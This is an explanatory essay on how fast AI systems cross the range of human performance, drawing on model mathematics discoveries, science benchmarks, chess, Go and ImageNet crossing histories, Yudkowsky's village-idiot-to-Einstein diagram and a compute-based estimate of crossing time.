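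The note offers four possible explanations for the difference between fields. People may have spent much more on AI searches for vulnerabilities, some problems may suit models better, companies may keep their algorithmic discoveries secret, and some of the data may be too poor to show a change. Secrecy could explain the lack of visible progress in training language models, where a faster method is commercially valuable, but it is a less plausible explanation for chess or compression. The evidence is also rough, because AI agents collected and analysed the data and METR expects that mistakes remain.

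### From a discovery to a place in the human range

Suppose a mathematician has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving any given famous problem. If she seriously attempts 30 of them in her career, she has about a 3% chance of solving at least one, so if she succeeds, she is probably better than we assumed. A model with the same ability that attempts 4,000 problems has a 98% chance of solving at least one, so we can infer very little about its skill from a single success.

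Chance cannot explain results like these. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving each problem would solve about four out of 4,000, not hundreds, and Astra solved the colouring problem in all six attempts, using three distinct arguments. The other possible explanation is that some famous problems were easier than their reputations suggested. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that this could be true even of problems on their own list.

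Human reputations also depend on selection. If a thousand equally able mathematicians each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a great problem, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, and her colleagues will call her a genius. Nobody publishes a list of the problems she failed to solve, or of the equally talented people who chose worse problems. It would be inconsistent to dismiss a model's discovery because of its failures while ignoring human scientists' failures.

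This reply is convincing if we rank models and mathematicians by what they have produced. By that measure, the best models of late 2026 belong near the top of the human range in solving stated mathematical problems. The reply is less convincing if we rank them by their chance of solving the next problem, because we don't have a complete record of failures for either group. But output matters more for predicting how much AI will add to mathematics, since even a low success rate is useful when each attempt takes little compute and a program can recognise the successes.

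Results are much harder to check outside mathematics. A drug candidate can't be checked in Lean, and a biologist with 4,000 AI-written hypotheses would need years of experiments to find the good ones. METR found no acceleration in chess programs or compression methods, which a computer can also score, so easy checking does not guarantee fast progress. But without it, making many attempts is much less useful, and judging which ideas to test matters more. The agents whose research papers the original authors rejected were weak at that judgment.

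Another objection is that these results needed patience more than insight. Scientific American attributes the non-sofic group to the model's "superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces", not to a profound intellectual leap. The objection has some merit, because a model can try combinations of ideas from thousands of papers long after a person would have given up. But human mathematicians also build most of their proofs from existing ideas, and Kun and Thom, whose own results the proof relied on, had not put these pieces together. The proof about points one unit apart is also hard to attribute to patience alone, because it used a branch of mathematics that specialists had not managed to use. If patience can produce results that experts thought required insight, a forecaster should expect models to make more discoveries, though perhaps not new theories that change which questions people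 ask.

The discoveries test models least on choosing questions. Mathew prompted the question about the Jacobian conjecture, Gromov had asked about sofic groups, and Bloom picked his 68 conjectures from a catalogue that took years to compile. Adamczewski and Bloom note that in much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it. Patel's original complaint was also about finding questions, since his imagined discoverer notices the connection between two symptoms without anyone telling her to look.

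The October manuscripts may contain a first exception. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because those problems were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked.

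## Does a model's place in the range depend on its average skill or its weakest one?

A model that settles famous mathematical problems but writes research papers that specialists reject has no single place in the human range. A forecaster first has to decide how to combine its skills, and there are three common rules for doing so:

- Average skill. Score each skill separately and take the mean, perhaps giving some skills more weight.
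- Weakest necessary skill. Rank the model by its lowest score among the skills that the job cannot do without.
- Performance on the whole job. Give the model and some people the same complete project and compare how often they succeed.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works much like an average. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, and models that do better on harder benchmarks get higher numbers. A single number makes models easy to compare, but excellent results in mathematics can hide poor ones elsewhere.

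### Six stages in a row

Suppose a research project has six stages, from choosing a question to writing up the result, and each must succeed before the next can begin. An agent that gets each stage right 95% of the time, independently, completes about 74% of its projects (0.95⁶). If its reliability at one stage falls to 30%, it completes about 23% (0.95⁵ × 0.30).

The weakened agent still has an average reliability of 84%. An agent with 84% reliability at every stage would complete 36% of its projects, but the weakened agent completes only 23%, so the average overstates how well it performs. Raising its five strong stages from 95% to 99% would increase its success rate to 29%, while raising the weak stage from 30% to 60% would double it to 46%.

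How much the weak stage matters also depends on how people organise the work.

| What happens at the weak stage | Stage succeeds | Project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30% | 23% |
| Up to three attempts, with a perfect check | 66% | 51% |
| Up to ten attempts, with a perfect check | 97% | 75% |
| Unlimited attempts, with a flawed check | 66% | 51% |
| A person with 95% reliability does it | 95% | 74% |

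The flawed check passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 30 are right and 70 are wrong, so the check passes 27 right answers and 14 wrong ones. Only 27 of the 41 answers that pass are right, and more attempts don't improve that share.

The table also assumes that each attempt has an independent 30% chance. If the agent instead keeps failing on the same projects, only a person or a different system can help.

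### The SDE benchmark

Real models can be as uneven as this invented agent. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, tested them on the Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE), a set of 1,125 questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Experts started with research projects that interested them, broke these into 43 kinds of task, called research scenarios, and collected questions for each.

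GPT-5 scored 0.85 out of 1 at retrosynthesis planning, working backwards from a target molecule to ingredients that could make it. It scored only 0.23 at working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra, which record how its atoms respond to radio waves in a strong magnetic field. Its average was 0.658, the highest of eleven models, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*.

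A low score on the SDE does not necessarily mean a low place in the human range. Some scenarios are nearly impossible even for experts without tools, such as inferring a metal's oxidation state from a compound's structure alone. Scientists also specialise, so nearly all of them would rank near the bottom if they were judged by their weakest result across all 43 scenarios. The weakest-skill rule makes sense only for the skills a particular job needs, and even then a laboratory can hire different people for different stages.

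Mixing models is a less promising way to cover a weakness. Song and colleagues found that leading models from four companies tended to do well and badly on the same scenarios. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two models' results was above 0.8. All four models missed the same four of 22 questions about making metal–organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals.

The SDE scores only cover models up to late 2025, but newer models are uneven on other tests. In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 57% over six types of analysis task, with 95% on its best type and 36% on its worst. It scored 79% on that worst type when it could choose from a list of answers, so an apparent gap in ability may partly reflect the question format. *SciDesignBench* (2026), which has 520 design tasks in 14 fields, found that no company's models were best at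 everything.

### A weak skill that tools improved

Espejo Morales, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem*, worked on the skill at which GPT-5 had scored 0.23. They gave existing models reference tables, software for processing spectra and a description of how chemists approach the problem, rather than training a new model. The agent received a molecule's raw spectra and chemical formula and proposed structures. It checked whether each structure contained the right atoms, whether the spectrum accounted for all the hydrogen, and whether the number of distinct chemical environments matched. These checks can show that a structure is wrong without revealing the right one.

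On 15 small molecules, the best version of the agent got the structure right on its first choice 71% of the time, compared with 67% for graduate students. That lead is less than one molecule, so the two seem about level. General coding agents without the special tools managed 40% with GPT-5.5 and 24% with Claude Opus 4.7. On 34 more complex, drug-like molecules, even the best version was right only about 20% of the time.

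These percentages aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 0.23, because the molecules were different and the SDE gives partial credit for similar structures. But the gap between the specialised agent and the general ones suggests that much of the weakness came from missing tools and checks. A forecaster who tests a model without them could predict that it will cross the human range later than it actually does.

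### Is the weakest skill really necessary?

Song and colleagues argue that the scenario a model handles worst often blocks a discovery. They ran eight complete projects, in which a model proposed hypotheses, received results from a simulation or other program, and tried again. These projects only partly support their argument.

In one project, the models searched 1.37 million metal compounds for the one whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all found it within 100 suggestions, although no model was good at the SDE questions about such compounds. A program scored every suggestion, so the models could succeed by noticing which changes helped, without reliably predicting a compound's properties.

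The opposite happened when the models planned complete routes for making a molecule. They had scored well on questions about single steps, but their full routes often contained invalid molecules or reactions, and the models did not beat older specialised programs. GPT-4o did better than GPT-5, largely because it made fewer of these errors.

A list of necessary skills is therefore a guess until somebody tests a model on the whole job. Measuring the whole job avoids that guess, which makes it the best of the three rules for forecasts about research. It also includes the effects of tools, retries and human help, if the test allows them.

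Good comparisons between models and scientists are expensive and rare. Terminal-Bench released a test of whole scientific workflows in August 2026. Claude Fable 5 had the best result in the mathematical sciences, at 33.3%, and a score of 14.8% tied for second place in the engineering sciences. These scores are weak evidence of where models fall in the human range unless scientists attempt the same workflows under similar conditions.

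### Do all the skills rise together?

The choice between average and weakest skill would matter less if one general ability controlled all the others, and there is good evidence that scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different benchmarks. The median is still 0.68 when the benchmarks come from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

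Factor analysis looks for hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain such correlations. If one factor explains most of the variation in scores, a model's result on one test is a good guide to its results on the others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used a related method on 19 models and five benchmarks and got 90%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a broader set of benchmarks and got about half. In tests of people, one factor typically explains 40–60%.

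Part of this pattern comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet tend to know more words because they are older. In the same way, later models are better than early ones at everything. When Krakauer compared only models from the same period, using four benchmarks, the common factor's share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. That fall may be due to chance, since the last group contained only four models. Studies also differ in the number of factors they find. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 analysis that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found one.

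Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Scores would look much the same in both worlds, so finding a common factor in them doesn't show which explanation is right.

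Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the contingent view in a weaker second pattern, which it calls "Claudiness". Models that score high on it, mostly Anthropic's, are good at agentic tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, which roughly matches what the company was known to prioritise. If the contingent view is right, skills that nobody pays to improve could stay weak for years.

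But even if a model's skills were perfectly correlated, it would not necessarily cross the human range in all of them at the same time. Suppose its chemistry and visual reasoning improve by the same amount each year, but its chemistry started much closer to the level of the best people. It would pass them in chemistry years earlier. The correlations are a reason to expect the weak skills to keep improving, but they do not show how far behind people those skills are now.

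### When the crossing begins and ends

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), written in late August, tries to date the crossing separately for different skills. Most people are nearly perfect at some abstract puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, while many models are the other way round, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both. The analysis therefore estimates four skills for the models and for nine groups of people. One of the four consists mainly of old question-answering tests that nobody has run on the latest models. The forecasts for the other three extend the recent trend in a straight line:

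| Skill | Best models in late August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | Already crossed |
| Agentic work | About level with a skilled generalist | Pass a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | About level with a skilled generalist | Reach a domain expert by spring 2027 and pass a top performer by mid-2028 |

Every model on the science scale since 2023 scores above the human groups. On these estimates, crossing the human range takes at least five years, from 2023 or earlier to mid-2028. According to the analysis, the science scale mostly rewards broad recall, so the early date does not mean that models have been better than humans at research since 2023.

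The later dates are very uncertain because the average model or human group has only about six scores, and 94% of the possible scores are missing. In four of the ten runs of the analysis, the best models were still below the average person at abstract puzzles. The dates also predate the release of GPT-6 Astra.

The analysis also assumes that a strong skill can make up for a weak one. An alternative version multiplied the skills together, much like the six-stage example, but did not produce a stable answer. With so little data, this failure is weak evidence against the multiplying version, and it does not show that strong skills make up for weak ones in a research project.

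The six-stage project shows how much the dates can depend on the rule. Suppose the best people are 95% reliable at every stage, and so complete 74% of their projects. Suppose also that a model is 99% reliable at the first five stages but only 30% reliable at the last. Its log-odds of success at that last stage rise by 1 each year.

| Test for passing the best people | Reliability needed at the weak stage | Time from now |
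|---|---|---|
| Better at one stage or more | Any | Already passed |
| Higher average reliability | 75% | Just under 2 years |
| More projects completed | 77% | Just over 2 years |
| Better at every stage | 95% | Nearly 4 years |

If the model could attempt the weak stage twice, and a perfect check identified any successful attempt, it would need only 52% reliability per attempt to complete more projects than people who get one attempt. It would reach that level within a year. A forecast that this model will pass the best people within three years is right if it refers to average skill or completed projects, but wrong if it refers to every skill.

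## How wide is the human range, and how long did earlier AI take to cross such ranges?

A forecast also depends on how far apart the weakest and strongest people are at the chosen skill or combination of skills. In 2008 Yudkowsky placed them very close together, which suggested that an AI that matched the weakest would soon pass the strongest. But game-playing programs took roughly two to five decades to go from beginner or amateur to champion level. In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated the distance, though he pointed out that AI was covering it in a small fraction of the field's history.

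### A mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky argued that people picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein because they meet only other people in everyday life. He drew a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a lot of empty space to their right.

He put the two people so close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and the genetic differences that made Einstein a genius may amount to small adjustments to the same brain design. "A chimp couldn't tell the difference between Einstein and the village idiot", he wrote. The village idiot's brain differs far more from a chimpanzee's than from Einstein's.

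The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless, because he had grown up on science fiction and imagined a computer the size of a planet at that end of the line. He admitted that fiction is not evidence. His better argument was that evolution shaped human brains for hunting and disputes over food, not for physics. A brain with trillions of synapses struggles to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. If an important insight takes five minutes, a person awake for 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 a month, and nobody comes close. A mind designed for research might therefore be much better at it than Einstein was.

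According to Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that from a less parochial viewpoint a dumb person and a clever one "have nearly indistinguishable minds". *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reports that Bostrom thought the gap between the village idiot and Einstein was probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

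Bostrom's point was partly about what people notice. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group discussion of his book, says this part of the book concerns a bias against noticing progress in things that seem stupid. An AI could improve at a steady rate for years while people kept calling it dumb, and then appear to leap past them.

### Room above people, and time to pass them

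People draw two conclusions from Yudkowsky's line, and either could be true without the other. The first is that minds much better than Einstein's are possible. The second is that developers would need little time or effort to get an AI from the village idiot's level to Einstein's.

An invented example in Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* shows the difference between how much room there is above the human range and how long it takes to cross that range. Computers gain two points a year on an intelligence scale. They match rats in 2020, chimpanzees in 2035, the village idiot in 2050, the average person in 2070 and Einstein in 2120. By 2190 they are as far above Einstein as he is above the village idiot, so there is plenty of room above him, but they still take 70 years to cross the human range. If Einstein were only two points above the village idiot, the crossing would take one year, with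 just as much room above him.

The crossing time therefore depends on the spacing, but Yudkowsky's line has no units, and anatomy does not supply any. An early reader of his essay, in Overcoming Bias' *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?*, pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. If sharing these structures put two minds close together on the line, a mouse would be right next to Einstein too, yet nobody expects an AI to get from one to the other overnight.

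AI Impacts therefore distinguishes between performance, meaning how well a mind does tasks, and development effort, meaning how hard it is to build a machine that performs that well. Forecasting the crossing time requires an estimate of development effort, and one way to get it is from how long developers have taken to cross similar ranges in the past.

### Forty-nine years of chess

Chess has the best records, because the Elo system rates people and programs on a scale with a fixed meaning. A player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 76%, whether the players are beginners or masters. Beginners are rated around 800, average players 1500 and professionals 2200. Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2882 in 2014.

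AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1957, when a program had a rating of about 800, and the end to 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902. That was above Garry Kasparov's 2851, the highest human rating at the time, and above Magnus Carlsen's later record. The end date is later than 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, because winning one match does not prove that a program is stronger overall.

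The human range, from 800 to 2882, is 2,082 points wide, so crossing it in 49 years means gaining about 42 points a year. A program 42 points better than last year's has an expected score of 56% against it, a modest improvement. At a constant 42 points a year, a program takes between 16 and 17 years to get from beginner to average, the same again to get from average to professional, and 16 years to get from professional to the record.

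Even a narrow group of experts covers a wide range. The 10,000th-best player in the world is rated about 2400, so a program improving at this rate would spend more than 11 years among the top 10,000.

Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best human players, but not much faster than before. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, 656 points above Rybka, a gain of 47 points a year. Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about 2% against it. The comparison is rough, because programs and people earn their ratings in different sets of games, but it supports Yudkowsky's view that there is room above the best people, at least in chess. This is less certain in science. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspects that growing complexity may one day block progress in AI research, and that the same obstacle may limit human intelligence. Bengio thinks this could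 explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their bigger brains.

The early chess ratings are poor evidence. The figure of 800 comes from a book that gives no source for it, and a chart that is also unsourced shows a program rated above 1000 in about 1950. Even if the start moved by seven years, the crossing would still have taken about half a century.

### Go, draughts and photographs

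Other crossings were mostly shorter than the one in chess, though nearly all of them took decades.

| Task | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the human record, 2006 | 49 years |
| Draughts | Respectable amateur, 1952 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best player, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | Beginner | High professional level | About 20 years |
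| Limit Texas hold 'em poker | Better than average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 years |
| Image classification | Untrained person, 2012 | Best trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

The poker dates come from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that used AI Impacts' method. Backgammon also took about 20 years, according to *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (Grace, 2015). Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, did much of this work.

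The Go dates involve some guesswork. Early programs did not play in tournaments, so their strength in 1987 is an informed estimate. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts the end of the crossing in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Because that match was short, Grace also considered a later version of AlphaGo, which won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie, or odds of about 8 to 1. If odds multiply, as they do in the Elo system, the later version would beat Ke Jie more than half the time as long as the earlier one would have beaten him in more than 11% of games.

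Go programs took most of those thirty years to get from beginner to strong amateur. Alexander notes that in 1997 the best program needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game, but by March 2016 AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Crossing the human range in Go therefore took 30 years if the range includes all players, and six months if it includes only professionals.

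Image classification is the clearest exception to the slow pattern. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to. For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI Impacts set the bottom of the human range by asking five people to try the task. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. AI Impacts set the top at 94.9%, the score of the better of two people who had studied the categories and practised on a few hundred images. The winning program of 2012 scored 84.7%, and a program in 2015 scored 95.5%.

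This crossing was so short partly because the range was narrow. Nobody classifies ImageNet images professionally, so nobody knows what a talented person could score after ten years of practice. The human range in chess would also be much narrower if players stopped after a few hundred games.

### Would science be more like chess or more like ImageNet?

AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists five tasks it has studied, four of which are games (chess, Go, draughts and StarCraft). The fifth, diagnosing eye damage caused by diabetes (diabetic retinopathy), is closer to image classification than to research. Grace accepts that board games, backgammon and poker could all be exceptions because their underlying problems are similar, even though programs use different methods to play them.

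Games may also have unusually wide human ranges. One reader of Grace's post suggests that people choose competitive activities partly because practice improves performance so much, which would explain why hardly anyone competes at tasks that everyone masters in a week.

People also tend to compare themselves with computers only when both have a chance of winning. A reader of *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* remarks that nobody holds contests between people and computers at compiling spreadsheets. Computers overtook people at arithmetic so quickly that there was hardly a contest to record. A list of famous contests therefore leaves out many of the fastest crossings. It also leaves out tasks at which machines have not yet reached the human range, such as handling objects deftly, and some of those crossings may be very slow.

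Another objection is that developers of early game programs had very little money. The first Go program was part of a 1968 thesis, and university groups built most of the leading poker programs, while the companies that now build language models spend vastly more. But in chess, at least, money could have bought only part of the crossing. According to Grace, a chess program gains 30 to 60 Elo points each time its hardware doubles in power. A thousand times as much hardware, or about ten doublings, would have added 300 to 600 points, equal to 7 to 14 years of progress at the historical rate. Covering the whole 2,082 points with hardware alone would have taken 35 to 69 doublings, and even 35 doublings would have required more than 30 billion times as much hardware.

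Chess programs gained so little from each doubling because they worked by examining possible moves, then the replies, then the replies to those. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead can take up to 30 times as much computation. Strong human players look at far fewer moves because they have learned from experience which ones to ignore.

Grace also very roughly estimated how much a chess player would gain from a brain twice the size. People's brain sizes have a standard deviation (SD) of about 10%, so a doubling is about seven SDs on a logarithmic scale. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one-third, so seven SDs of size correspond to a little over two SDs of intelligence. If intelligence accounts for about half of the variation in chess skill, the player would gain around 300 Elo points, five to ten times what a chess program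 gains from a doubling of computing power. At 300 points per doubling of brain size, seven doublings, a factor of 128, would cover the whole human range.

This estimate rests on weak correlations, and people with bigger brains may be slightly cleverer for reasons other than size. But it shows how an AI that scaled more like a brain could cross the range much sooner than chess programs did. On GPQA, language models went from slightly above skilled non-experts to slightly above the average expert in a year and a half, which is closer to the pace of progress on ImageNet than in chess.

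The choice of beginner also changes how long the crossing takes. In AI Impacts' analysis of ImageNet, a beginner gets about 19% of the images wrong, and programs passed that level in 2012. In *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a beginner makes about twice as many errors as the practised annotator, or roughly 10%, and programs reached that level in 2013. AI Impacts treats the annotator's 5.1% error rate as trained human performance and ends its crossing there in 2015. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same score as average and ends its crossing in 2017, when a program made half as many errors. The crossing takes three years by AI Impacts' definitions and four by the other project's.

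*AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives 14 years as the time AI took to go from beginner to average at text summarisation, but it compares programs that did different tasks. The beginner program, from 2005, copied important sentences out of a document, while the average program, from 2019, wrote new ones. The 14 years therefore can't be a crossing time for either task.

These problems make 49 years no more natural a forecast for science than three years, though none of them would reduce a crossing time of decades to days. Grace adds that a general ability made up of many narrow skills, each crossing its own range gradually and at a different time, would probably not cross the human range much faster than those skills do.

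### Why similar brains perform so differently

Chess programs needed half a century to get from the level of a bad human player to that of the best one, which seems odd if human brains have nearly the same design. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) answers that a genius may have a better-working copy of the same design rather than a better design.

She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon because nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already gone into it. A first car built from scratch contains none of that work. Its builder might expect it to catch up with the fastest rocket car soon after it matches the slowest, but that might take two centuries.

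An AI that performs as badly as the village idiot need not have anything like the village idiot's brain. Grace points out that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. AI outperformed the dead long ago, but that did not mean it was about to outperform the living.

Harmful mutations are one reason copies of a good design could work less well. Every generation adds new ones, and natural selection slowly removes them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each child has two new harmful mutations and selection removes 1% of all the harmful mutations people carry in each generation. The average will settle at 200 per person, because selection then removes two per generation, which matches the number added. If the number varies by chance with an SD of about 14, most people will carry between 170 and 230. If many of these mutations affect the brain, people will differ in intelligence.

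They would differ in this way whether brains were easy or hard to improve. As AI Impacts puts it, breaking a random piece of a machine often makes it worse, but adding a random piece doesn't make it better. The argument removes Yudkowsky's reason for expecting AI to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that the crossing must be slow. AI Impacts accepts this and concludes that human variation reveals little about the pace of AI.

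Alexander found the mutation explanation plausible but insufficient. Mutations might explain why people differ, but not why an average person seems so much closer to Einstein than to a mouse, even though chess programs took so long to get from the average person's level to the champion's.

He considered the possibility that people do some tasks with parts of the brain poorly suited to them. The brain solves difficult equations in milliseconds to catch a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. He compares it to a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a building game. When she needs a calculator, she has to build one out of blocks inside the game, and it does only a couple of sums a second. Perhaps bad chess players use their brains in a similarly indirect way, while masters have found a way to use more of the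 brain's power. This fits the history of computer chess, where the first complete program already played about as well as a human beginner. If bad human chess is close to the worst possible chess, the human range begins near the bottom of the scale.

But Alexander saw a problem with this explanation. On his account of roundabout thinking, the human range at driving should have been narrow, because driving relies on vision and movement, which brains have evolved to do well. Yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

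He therefore took seriously the possibility that the human range is enormous. On an invented scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee would be gaining four points a year. At that rate it would need another 45 years to reach Einstein, and it would spend nearly all of them within the human range or just below it. He also looked at a real measurement, brain volume, which ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men and ranges from 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. The gap between the largest and smallest human brains was thus not much smaller than the gap between the smallest human brain and the largest chimpanzee one. This is only suggestive, because brain volume is a poor guide to a person's intelligence.

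Alexander points out that a range that wide would not be entirely reassuring. If evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to Einstein in a short time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design is right. He compares intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen.

Some of the variation comes from training rather than differences in brains. The people who set the top score on ImageNet differed from AI Impacts' five volunteers mainly in having studied the categories. One reader of *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* makes the same point about chess. A champion is usually both clever and very well trained, so the distance from beginner to champion reflects both. Measuring the range of general intelligence would require comparing people with equal training, which would probably narrow the range in chess a good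 deal. It would narrow the range in science too, but a forecaster who wants to know when AI will match working scientists should still include the effect of training, because those scientists are trained.

Small differences in ability can also produce large differences in output. If one scientist is 50% better than another at each stage of a six-stage project, and the advantages multiply, she will produce about 11 times as much (1.5⁶). Shockley's finding that top researchers were often ten times as productive as the least productive could therefore reflect much smaller differences in ability. Under the same assumptions, an AI that improved by only 50% at every stage would cross a range that looks more than tenfold when measured in papers. So Yudkowsky's small differences in design and AI Impacts' large differences in performance are compatible, and neither alone is enough to estimate how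 many years AI would take to cross the human range.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

By 2023 people had begun to test the diagram against language models. If GPT-2 was roughly at the chimpanzee's level in 2019 and GPT-4 was above the village idiot's in 2023, that progress took about four years. The diagram shows a much smaller gap between the village idiot and Einstein, so at that pace an AI Einstein should have appeared within about a year, and none did. Placing GPT-2 at the chimpanzee's level is arbitrary, but the models plainly did not cross the human range in days.

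In 2025 an X user wrote that the biggest lesson of the past few years was that the "tiny gap" chart, which places the village idiot close to Einstein, was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance between them, at least partly out of "youthful idealism". He said that his peers had made a clear bet against him and that he had won it. He also said that the distance was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1.

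Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years, which is much shorter than the 49 years that chess took. But if AI reached the level of the village idiot with GPT-4o in May 2024, it had been in the human range for only about a year when he wrote, so most of the five years were still ahead. By late 2026 it had been there for two and a half years. In that time the best models came to rank near the top of the human range at solving stated mathematical problems, but not at carrying out whole research projects.

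Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, welcomed Yudkowsky's concession. He had long regarded the village idiot claim as the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being wrong about how AI would develop, and he complained that they had never publicly acknowledged the error. Another commenter objected that the original essay was about how much room there is above Einstein, and that the slow progress of language models doesn't refute that point. Shlegeris agreed that he had been sloppy. He had thought Yudkowsky was admitting a mistake about how long or how hard it would be to get from one level to another, and he said he fully accepted the essay's point about the room above Einstein.

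Yudkowsky then told him that he had nothing to take back. The mistake Yudkowsky had admitted was indeed about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He had not withdrawn his separate claim about how much room there is above human intelligence.

People disagreed about how bad the mistake was. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would at some point become far smarter than anything else within weeks or hours. A crossing of several years is slow by comparison. But his prediction was about a burst of improvement later in AI's development, and the speed of ordinary progress before then is only indirect evidence about it. Others thought it was too early to judge. Until late 2024 many people said language models could not reason at all, and by the following summer two of them had reached gold-medal standard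 at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Some doubted that AI had begun to cross the human range, because models might beat weak professionals at most parts of a job and still be unable to do the whole job unaided. If entering that range means being able to replace a worker completely, AI had not yet entered it in many professions, so nobody could say how long crossing it would take.

A more fundamental reply was that language models are a poor test of the claim, because they first learn by imitating what people have written. The internet has a vast number of examples of ordinary thinking and very few of genius. Models might therefore reach an ordinary level quickly and then improve slowly as good examples run short, even if the step from an ordinary mind to a brilliant one is small. A design that did not depend on imitation might cross the whole range in a single training run. Steven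 Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, also forecasts that a different kind of AI would cross it much faster.

Critics answered that measured progress had not slowed when models reached an ordinary human level. For instance, the length of the tasks that models could do had grown at least as fast afterwards as before. Defenders of the claim replied that it was about how far a model gets within one training run, whereas the critics were comparing successive models, each of which needed months of new research. Both positions can be true, because a series of models can improve steadily even if each one stops near the level of the examples it was trained on.

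The imitation argument has weakened as developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, which does not need a better thinker to copy. Models have since solved problems that no person had solved, so a shortage of human examples is not an absolute limit. But a model trained this way has usually learned to imitate people first. Its progress is therefore good evidence about the next language model, but much weaker evidence about an AI that learns by some other method from the start.

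## How many years would steady progress take to cross the range?

Steady progress would take about three and a half years to carry models from the level of the median member of a large profession to that of its best member, on one forecaster's rough estimates. Other defensible numbers give anything from a few months to seven years. The calculation assumes that effective compute grows at a constant rate and that each order of magnitude (OOM, a factor of ten) adds the same number of standard deviations (SDs) of ability:

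**crossing time in years = width of the range in SDs ÷ (OOMs of effective compute a year × SDs gained per OOM)**

In a 2025 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude, and that models gain 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) per order of magnitude. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 1.4 SDs a year. He puts the best of 2 million people about 5 SDs above the median, a distance models would cross in about 3.5 years at that rate (5 ÷ 1.4).

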